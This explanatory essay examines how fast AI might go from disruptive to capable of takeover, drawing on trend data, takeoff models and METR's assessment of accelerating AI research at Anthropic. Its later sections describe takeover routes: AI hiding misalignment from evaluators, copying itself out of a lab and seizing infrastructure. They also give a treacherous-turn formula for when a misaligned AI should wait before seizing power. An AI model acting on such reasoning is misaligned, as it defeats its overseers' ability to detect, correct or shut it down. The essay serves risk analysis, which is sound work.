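AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most thorough attempt to find out. The group collected 38 historical trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing, and calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each new record came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the *discontinuity* is 95 years.

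The group called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point broke from it. Ten events produced a large, robust jump, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight had risen from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. In 1945, the atomic bomb raised it to about 4,500 times that of TNT.

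Of the trends, 32% contained at least one such jump. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than to an average. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, roughly estimates that four had a large and robust jump, and even four may be too many.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the chance that an average trend had a large, robust jump at about 0.1% in any given year, or about 1% over a decade. These jumps were large enough to account for about 14% of all progress. The 1% figure is therefore a sensible starting estimate of the chance that AI will make such a jump at some point in the next ten years. For the chance that AI will cross a particular level, such as the takeover threshold, during a jump, 14% is a better starting estimate. Both numbers are probably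 too high for technology in general, and neither is adjusted for anything special about AI.

The details mostly favour Christiano. Large jumps were common in features that nobody was mainly aiming for, such as the size of a ship. The *Great Eastern* of the 1850s weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The researchers found no large jumps in any of the six measures they examined of how well a product did its main job. Progress in chess programs was so smooth that a single point four years ahead of the trend caught Grace's eye.

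However, AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years of progress, and much smaller jumps could matter a great deal here. If the disruption and takeover thresholds were four years of progress apart, a four-year jump would take AI from one to the other at once. The near absence of century-long leaps in history therefore doesn't rule out AI skipping the intermediate period.

Grace also describes how a smooth trend can produce a sudden result. The Wright brothers' first plane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners, but it could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Planes became faster and flew further year by year without affecting the record for the fastest crossing. In 1919, when their range reached about 1,600 miles, John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record reflected all the improvements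 in speed since 1903 at once.

Long-range missiles did the same in 1957. A missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to be far faster than a plane. People could have predicted the jump from the trend in rocket speeds, but not from the record for crossing the Atlantic alone.

To take over, an AI may need to be good enough at hacking, planning, persuasion and hiding its intentions all at once, and being excellent at only three of them may get it nowhere. If so, there would be no partial takeovers while the last ability caught up, though people measuring each ability separately might still see a takeover coming. This is one way to read Grace's remark that a takeover needs no step change.

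### Davidson's model of a continuous but fast takeoff

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued largely by example. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate how long a continuous takeoff would last. According to the abstract Open Philanthropy published, he asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by 2020 economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

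Davidson's model, which Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten in June 2023, places every AI system on a single scale, the *effective compute* used to train it. This is the amount of computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. Davidson estimated that an AI capable of doing 100% of tasks would take between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as one capable of doing 20%, most likely around 10,000 times. He expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year for some time. At that rate, AI would cross a 10,000-fold gap in four years.

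Two feedback loops then speed up AI progress. Better AI attracts more investment, which pays for larger training runs, and it also does more of the AI research itself. Training a system takes far more computation than running it, so a company that could afford to train the first human-level AI could also run an enormous number of copies. In one rough example, Davidson supposed that doubling the quality of AI software would by then take four million years of human research, which a hundred million AI researchers would finish within weeks.

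The model also allows for bottlenecks. Davidson borrowed a standard formula from economics, in which a number called ρ (rho) controls how well one input can replace another. In a simplified version with two equally important inputs, thinking (T) and equipment (E), it reads:

research output = (½T^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Davidson set ρ at −0.5, a value taken from comparable parts of the economy. With that value and a fixed amount of equipment, a hundred times as much thinking gives only about 3.3 times as much research, and even unlimited thinking gives only four times as much. So in the model, clever AI still needs chips and laboratories.

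Even with these bottlenecks, Davidson's best guess was that AI would need only about three years to go from 20% to 100% of tasks, and another one to twelve months to become superintelligent. Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but dangerously steep.

Davidson's three years measure the time between two levels of AI ability, which is not quite the same as the time between disruption and takeover. They leave out the time people take to adopt AI, and AI might be able to take over before it could do every task. The model also mostly leaves out the worry of Yudkowsky and his colleagues that someone may find a new kind of AI that makes forecasts based on computing power irrelevant.

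The report is also dated now. Davidson published it in January 2023 and guessed that investors would fully wake up to AI around 2034. Five months later, Alexander already thought that was far too late. The model's central date for human-level AI was 2043. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats Davidson's model as one of several earlier methods that newer forecasts could build on.

Davidson returned to the question in 2025 with a co-author, in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* They considered what would happen after AI had fully automated AI research, if the gains came only from better software. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at recent rates would then take less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation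 and put little faith in the exact numbers. If the 60% case is right, and AI research is fully automated by the time AI crosses the disruption threshold, then thresholds three years apart at recent rates would leave a window of less than a year.

### How long would the window be?

The following example uses illustrative figures, not forecasts, to show how much the speed of progress matters. Suppose that AI would take four years to get from the disruption threshold to the takeover threshold at the old pace of progress, and that it passes through every level of ability in between.

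| Pace of progress after the disruption threshold | Window |
|---|---|
| The old pace | 4 years |
| Twice the old pace | 2 years |
| Starts at twice the old pace, then doubles every six months | About 11½ months |
| Ten times the old pace | Just under 5 months |
| Any pace, if AI crosses the takeover threshold first | None |

Only the accelerating case needs more than division. The pace starts at twice the old one and doubles every six months, so after *t* years it is 2 × 4^t times the old pace. Total progress by then is (4^t − 1) ÷ ln 2, measured in years at the old pace. This reaches four when *t* is about 0.96 years. The first six months cover about 1.4 years' worth of progress, and the next five and a half months cover the other 2.6.

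Acceleration also makes the distance between the thresholds matter less. If they were ten years apart instead of four, a steady doubled pace would give a window of five years. In the accelerating case, the window would be about 18 months, only six and a half months longer than with the four-year gap. So even if takeover is much harder than disruption, the window could still be short unless progress stays reasonably steady.

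Christiano's four-year doubling of world output would fit into only the first window in the table. His prediction depends on the speed of progress as much as on its smoothness, and he has never been certain of the speed. Alexander reports that Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff even while arguing for a slow one.

*Intermediate Superintelligence*, a Second Thoughts blog post written when GPT-4 was new, expected AI to spend years, "if not decades", only modestly ahead of humans. During that time, people would get practice at managing systems smarter than themselves and would have warning shots to learn from. The post expected progress to take this long because training runs are slow and need scarce hardware, so even brilliant AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting. Without such bottlenecks, smooth progress alone would not provide those years.

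A short window might also be hard to see from outside. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, robots and spacecraft. On the fast view she describes, AI automates AI research and becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology barely changes. Then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months, weeks or even days. The technology most people can see would jump, even though AI's abilities had been rising rapidly but smoothly. On the slow view, AI cannot improve itself that quickly until it has also automated chip factories and the rest of the physical supply chain, so outsiders would notice changes earlier, though the world would still become unrecognisable within a few years.

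Continuous progress guarantees that AI will pass through every intermediate level of ability. But if progress is fast enough, AI could pass through those levels before most people notice or anyone puts the intermediate systems to use.

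## How could AI take over without visible disruption first?

AI could pass through every intermediate level of ability without the public seeing it, if this happened inside the company building it. People who expect a sudden takeover usually describe a company that automates its own research and whose internal models pull far ahead of the ones it sells. The internal models are misaligned, but nobody at the company finds out or acts in time, and outsiders learn of the problem only when they can no longer stop it.

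### From automated research to loss of control

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*, 2026) that AI may become especially good at AI research because companies are trying hard to make it so and can check the results quickly. For example, a company can ask an AI to train a small model in half the usual time and then measure how close it came. Many small improvements of this sort add up. Greenblatt expects AI to be doing all AI research by about 2030 or 2031. His median guess is that it would then make four or five years' worth of progress in one year. For comparison, a little over three years separated GPT-4 from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

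AI systems doing research would not need customers. They would run in data centres, working on problems set by the organisation running them, while shops, hospitals and government offices carried on as before.

Today, a company that finishes a model three months before releasing it is three months ahead of the public. At the pace Greenblatt expects, those three months would bring as much progress as 12 to 15 months do now. Journalists, regulators and most outside researchers examine released models, so they would be judging the danger by a model that was a year or more of progress, at today's pace, behind the company's newest one. Greenblatt thought in August that Anthropic might already have a somewhat better model internally than Mythos 5.

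The company's staff can see the internal models, so this route also requires them to miss the misalignment or fail to act on it. They could miss it even if the AI isn't deceiving them. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton warned in November that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a developer who penalises a model for lying. The model may learn not to lie, or it may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect, and its test results could look the same either way.

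Tests also become less informative once a model can recognise them. In a November lecture, Christiano said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Automated research would make the problem worse. In his interview with Patel, Christiano explained that developers hope AI will work out how to control superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. If the AI systems doing that research were misaligned, the company would be relying on them to detect their own misalignment.

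*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's account of a possible AI takeover. A group of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of it and copies itself outside the company. Billions of superhuman copies take control of infrastructure that runs on the internet, then overthrow the United States government. People outside the company might see nothing unusual until the copies begin to spread.

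Even if people saw disruption in the last days of human control, they might misunderstand it, so it would not guarantee a useful warning. Christiano argued in his lectures that an AI working against a government could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If the government tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people could not easily tell whether the trouble came from the AI, from officials abusing it or from the technology companies.

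The early stages of this route are more convincing than the final one. Carlsmith points out that an AI can far outperform the best individual workers and still lose to large organisations with the best technology, including AI on their side. Manufacturing and developing new technology also need equipment that people would notice. So to take over secretly, an AI would have to become strong enough through computation alone, perhaps without physical experiments, to beat everyone else once it acts openly. Christiano thinks this is possible. People who doubt it can accept that research will speed up enormously inside a laboratory and still expect a long public struggle afterwards.

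### Christiano's figures

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent RLHF, and later became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 and sits on its safety committee. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he gave his forecasts in November as a private citizen, not on behalf of the board.

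He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems "call the shots" and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. This definition comes from the first of his three Toronto lectures, which *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes another estimate from the lectures, and the remaining figures come from the interview with Patel.

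| Outcome | Within | Assumption | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One year | Nobody slows down | About 1 in 3 | Patel |
| AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% | Patel |
| AI takeover | One year | Developers go full speed, without precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% | Patel |
| Misalignment leaves you dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally | One year | None stated | Perhaps 20% | Wilkins |
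| AI takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | About 50% | Wells |

These are rough judgements. "Nearer 10% than 1%" could mean anything above about 5%, so it does not clearly conflict with the 20%, which also covers collateral damage. If nobody slows down, Christiano gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance and takeover more than 10%. If an AI needs to be superintelligent to take over, these figures imply that superintelligence arriving within the year has at least a 30% chance of taking over before the year ends. This fits his judgement that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

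He worries about the short term mainly because companies are automating AI research, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of the work that goes into it. He thinks AI could go from having moderate effects to being superhuman in a few months. Recent events also changed his mind, including METR's finding of faster progress and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month.

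He has a separate reason to expect misalignment. He said in his statement on joining the board, reported in Chinese in 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), that reinforcement learning teaches models to get as much reward as possible. In theory, this could lead them to seek power and resources, undermine human control and cover their tracks. He thought recent incidents had shown that the danger was more than theoretical.

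Christiano also doubts that anyone would react in time. He told Patel that companies' risk assessments are probably too immature to show when things are starting to go wrong. He considers their security weak as well, so someone might steal a dangerous model that a company had held back, which is part of his case for a pause.

Other forecasters who take the same possibility seriously disagree about how soon to expect it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two of them about an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027, but Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20%. If nobody slows down, Christiano thinks superintelligence is more likely within one year than Erdil thinks it is before 2029. The mathematical results he cites show that AI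 can do outstanding work where its answers are easy to check. They are much weaker evidence that it could outwit a government, which would act unpredictably and fight back.

### The treacherous turn

A sudden takeover is more likely to surprise people if the AI has behaved well beforehand. In 2014, Bostrom used the term *treacherous turn* for the moment when a misaligned AI, having cooperated while it was weak, becomes strong enough to stop cooperating. Its goals need not change, because it loses its reason to cooperate once its developers can no longer retrain it or switch it off.

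Carlsmith adds that good behaviour would also help such an AI gain influence. An AI that wants to affect the world has reason to seek release, which is more likely if it is useful and seems trustworthy. It might keep behaving well long after its release, and Carlsmith suggests that its incentives might change only once other misaligned systems had disrupted civilisation. In that case the treacherous turn would follow visible disruption, so a patient AI does not by itself rule out a period of disruption before takeover.

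For a treacherous turn to happen, the AI needs goals that reach beyond its current task and survive further training, since a model whose only goal is to finish that task has no reason to wait. It must also understand that it is an AI, that people can change it, and that a test differs from real use. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, often gave false information, but Carlsmith does not count this as an early sign of the problem, which requires a much more sophisticated system.

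The AI must also have reason to be patient. Suppose that an attempt to seize power would succeed with probability *p* now and *q* later, and that *r* is the chance that the AI will still exist, with the same goals, when the later opportunity comes. If it gets only one attempt and cares about nothing but success, it does better to wait when

r × q > p

Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of taking over if it tries now and a 50% chance if it tries in two years. If it has a 20% chance of lasting that long unchanged, waiting gives it a 10% chance overall, so it should wait. But if its developers replace their models every few months, its chance of lasting might be only 1%. Waiting would then give it a 0.5% chance, and it would do better to act at once, even though it would almost certainly fail. Fast progress therefore gives an AI a reason to wait, because a later attempt is more likely to succeed,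 but also a reason to act early, because each model is replaced sooner. An AI that expected its successors to share its goals would have more reason to wait.

Finally, a takeover without visible disruption requires that no other system acts rashly in the meantime and alerts people to the danger. If ten misaligned systems each had an 80% chance of waiting, and each decided independently, the chance that all ten waited would be only about 11%. But systems with similar training might well make the same decision, in which case the chance could be close to 80%.

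### Would weaker systems fail visibly first?

Some systems may be less patient, which is one reason sceptics expect smaller failures first. Carlsmith partly agrees and expects warning shots, because weak systems are easier to stop and worse at predicting when someone will stop them.

He also describes how there might be few or no warning shots, even if AI improved gradually. An AI that understands the world well enough to see that power would be useful might also understand what happens to an AI that gets caught. If so, AI systems would go almost directly from not seeking power to seeking it carefully. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against the most extreme version of this idea, because AI agents sought resources and deceived people clumsily enough for investigators to find out. But nobody knows how long AI agents will stay that clumsy.

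A fall in the number of incidents could mean that developers had fixed the problem, or that newer models had become better at predicting what people would detect. Carlsmith worries that people would assume the problem had been fixed, perhaps deciding that the early models had misbehaved because they were not very intelligent. He writes that adults can easily spot a young child's lies, but not those of a much cleverer adult.

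### Would people correct the failures they saw?

Carlsmith uses *correction* to mean noticing that an AI is seeking power in unintended ways and preventing it from getting that power. This can be easy, as when a lab sees a model try to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the model down, but it is much harder once an AI has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

He thinks correction might well be enough to avert catastrophe. People could contain increasingly severe failures, including some in which AI systems stole money or seized infrastructure. Each serious failure could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements, and a frightening one could produce worldwide bans that would otherwise seem impossible. Societies have held back from powerful technologies before. Accidents helped to greatly reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and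 ethical objections have kept people from cloning humans.

Carlsmith still thinks relying on warning shots is too optimistic. Developers may train away the behaviour that people noticed without changing the goals that caused it. Some may carry on despite knowing the danger, because they think the risk is small or the profits are worth it, and their rivals will then feel pressure to do the same. He compares this to climate change, which was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. Rapid progress makes correction harder because people have less time to learn from one failure before more capable systems arrive.

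But he does not think that catastrophe requires a sudden jump. He separates several ideas that people often conflate, including fast progress, progress that breaks with earlier trends, one group pulling far ahead of the rest, and AI improving itself. Any of these could increase the danger, but his argument assumes none of them. If nearly all the most capable AI systems sought power in unintended ways, and those systems drove most scientific and economic growth, people would be in a weak position even if the situation had developed slowly. In 2021, he put the chance of this kind of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

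This better supports the claim that AI could take over than the claim that it could do so without warning. In one step of Carlsmith's argument, misaligned AI systems seek power on a scale that causes, for example, more than a trillion dollars of damage, and in a later step they disempower humanity. Both could happen on the same day. But if progress is gradual, they could be years apart, and people would see increasingly serious failures before losing control.

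### Losing control without a single event

Control could also pass to AI without a rebellion. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described two possibilities. In the first, "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes society better and better at achieving whatever it can measure, while goals that are harder to measure fall behind. A police force might, for instance, reduce reported crime without making anyone safer. In the second, "going out with a bang", training produces systems that try to expand their own influence. These systems come to dominate and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. Christiano wrote that the popular image of a powerful AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage was "probably not what failure will look like".

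The world might look very good for a time. Sam Clarke's summary of the piece describes AI systems gradually taking on law enforcement, manufacturing and the running of companies, while most people become much richer. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this to hiring 100 billion employees. Once people had handed over so much work, the AI systems together would be far more powerful than humans and could prevent them from taking it back.

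*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar argument about competition. It describes two investment firms with equally good AI traders. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows its AI blindly. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm will make far more trades and far more money. The essay predicts the same across the economy, so that people who insist on understanding their AI lose out to people who don't. AI would never need to seize the power grid or the financial system, because humans would "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically".

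Taking back control from AI would then do serious harm. If a hospital saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it, switching the AI off means letting 100 people die every week. The essay also cites the death of Thomas Edison in 1931, when the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the country instead held a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Persuading people to switch off AI would be much harder, because they would first have to agree that there was a threat.

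The example of the two firms assumes that the AI is reliable. Where mistakes are expensive, a firm that checks its AI's work may outlast one that does not, and laws can require checks even when checking costs firms money. Pilots and doctors still make decisions that a company might save money by automating. But checking helps only as long as people can follow the AI's reasoning, which would become harder as AI's abilities further exceeded theirs.

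A gradual loss of control would happen in public, unlike a takeover from a secret laboratory. AI would first have to spread through most of the economy, so people would see enormous changes in how they lived and worked. They could still miss the change in who held power, because there might be no particular day on which humans lost it. A long intermediate period could then end in a takeover that nobody noticed, perhaps after years that most people had found prosperous. If people later tried to regain control, they could meet armed resistance, since by then AI might run the armies too.

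Christiano's 2026 scenario is closer to the sudden takeover that he considered unlikely in 2019, though Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, it is remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. The gradual and sudden routes can also combine. *Takeover Not Required* predicts that the first AI able to threaten humanity will already be running much of the economy, because people give the most work to the best system they have. If people had already connected earlier versions of an AI to much of the world's infrastructure, a version that became superhuman over a few months inside a laboratory might therefore not have to break into it.

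## Is AI speeding up its own development fast enough to cut the middle short?

A takeover that starts inside a laboratory requires AI research to get far ahead of everything else. METR found that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, but doubling the pace would by itself only halve the time between disruption and takeover. That time would shrink to months only if each improvement in AI made the next one come sooner.

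### When does feedback accelerate?

Many processes use their own output to grow without accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the example of an economy, which uses some of its goods and services to build physical capital, such as factories, that makes more goods. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of the inputs takes less time than the last, even though it adds twice as much. In AI research, better AI speeds up the search for new ideas, but researchers find the easy ideas first and have to work harder for the rest.

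In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked which of these forces would be stronger. They imagined an AI company where AI did all the research and the supply of chips stayed the same. Further progress would have to come from software, which includes the design of the neural network, the training method, the data and the tools around the model. They call runaway progress under those conditions a *software intelligence explosion*.

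In their model, the result depends on a single number:

r = how many times software doubles in quality each time cumulative research effort doubles

Software doubles in quality when it lets the same computers do twice as much, such as run twice as many equally good AI researchers. Cumulative effort means all the research ever done on the problem, because today's technology builds on all of it. Doubling a company's research staff therefore would not immediately double the quality of its software.

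To double the quality of its software, a company must multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). If r is 1, the total has to double, if r is 2 it has to grow by only 41%, and if r is 0.5 it has to quadruple. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI researchers run on the improved software, so they also work twice as fast as they did last time. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed, each doubling takes

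2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table starts from a first doubling that takes six months, which is an illustration and not a forecast.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 15.5 years |
| 0.8 | Takes 19% longer | About 3 years 8 months |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | Takes 11% less time | About 2 years |
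| 2 | Takes 29% less time | About 17 months |

The dividing line is r = 1. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reaches the same condition for fully automated research on a constant stock of computers. Above r = 1, the equations reach infinity in a finite time. With r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 21 months. Real software would reach some limit first, but the model doesn't show where.

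If r is near the dividing line, people would have trouble telling which side of it r was on during the first few doublings. Five doublings take about two years if r is 1.2 and under four if it is 0.8, and noisy data could easily hide that difference. The gap is much wider by the tenth doubling, which comes after about three years if r is 1.2 and about twelve if it is 0.8.

### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r from the past by comparing two growth rates. Suppose software had doubled every year while cumulative research effort doubled every 18 months. In three years, software would have doubled three times and effort twice, so r would be 1.5.

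Eth and Davidson did this with evidence on software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which puts r above 1. If so, the first AI able to do all AI research might produce dramatically better AI within months, even without more chips. They expected two things to slow progress, a shortage of computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. But they thought neither would necessarily stop progress from accelerating, since better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

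*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses much less confidence in numbers like these. It attributes the wide disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, and describes the data and models behind existing estimates as flawed. Counting researchers does look like a crude way to measure effort. Past researchers had more computing power every year, but the thought experiment removes that growth. If some of their success came from the extra computers, an estimate that counts only people overstates their contribution and makes r too high.

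*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a new paper on how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself. Historical data can't answer this, because people did nearly all the research until recently. A company where AI already does much of the work would provide better evidence.

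### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how it was done. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

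The doubling is relative to Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and it applies to *well-specified tasks*, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR called the estimate highly uncertain, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that most but not all of the team agreed with it.

The evidence that outsiders can see comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score.

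| Estimate | Pace, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Growth in AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Growth in AECI scores, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval around the 1.9 is too narrow. According to Brinsa, it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of which models to include. METR also tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. These produced the range from 1.1, which would mean hardly any change, to 2.9, and most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

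METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, so an ordinary recovery could look like acceleration.

Some of the evidence points the other way. METR had scores for models Anthropic had not released, and dated each one from the day most of the company's employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), writes that someone looking only at public models could explain the data as a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in the rate before or after. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to believe, and including them raised the estimate from about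 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

A different measure gives a similar result. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months instead of every seven, which is 1.75 times as fast. But growth slowed across the examples Anthropic chose. Its models went from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to 90-minute tasks a year later, a 22-fold increase, and then to 12-hour tasks the year after, an eightfold increase. Three models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

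### What caused the speed-up?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

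If AI caused 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, and other factors would account for the remaining 0.2. That speedup would still come mostly from people working with AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

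Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for the length of the window, and it is evidence against a roadblock in the near future. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check which ones METR considered or why it dismissed them.

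METR could tell readers where a redaction affected its conclusions but could not describe most of the evidence that had persuaded it. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers speed up too. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic also dropped another planned review before METR had reached any conclusion. That review was to cover how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

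The timing gives some reason for caution. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news that its models were improving faster. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the industry to slow down during part of the same period. METR's investigators also do not seem to have hoped for or expected their findings. Mowshowitz says that the team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

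Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction during 2026. In April, it said AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. In August, its public risk report said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated from one of the report's indicators that the true figure might be 1.97.

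These figures matter to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. The company said in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had passed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the doubling threshold.

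### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's figures on its own staff suggest a far larger change than METR's. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when Claude could work longer without help.

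Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. An engineer who asks Claude for a tool may get 500 lines where 200 would have done. People also ask for things they would never have bothered to write themselves. Some of these are toys, but others are useful. In April, Claude made 800 or more fixes that cut one class of error a thousandfold, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

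Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for research as a whole. His July 2026 note has the title *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. *Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises what a researcher gets done. Kwa started by supposing that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the standard economic formula for combining two inputs, with M as the increase in code and β as the share of time that went on coding, the result is

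uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This assumes that researchers can replace other work with code to a moderate degree. Kwa found that changing the assumption makes little difference. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code. The hours they saved went into the rest of their research, and the uplift is still 2.75. If code is a very good replacement, researchers will have spent nearly all their time coding, so AI needs to have made coding only about four times faster, and the uplift is about 3.1.

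The quality of the code affects Kwa's estimate more. If AI helps much more with routine code than with important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. An earlier METR trial found that developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value from that trial reduces the eightfold increase at Anthropic to a real increase of about 4.4 times, and the uplift to around 2. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is roughly 2.5. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

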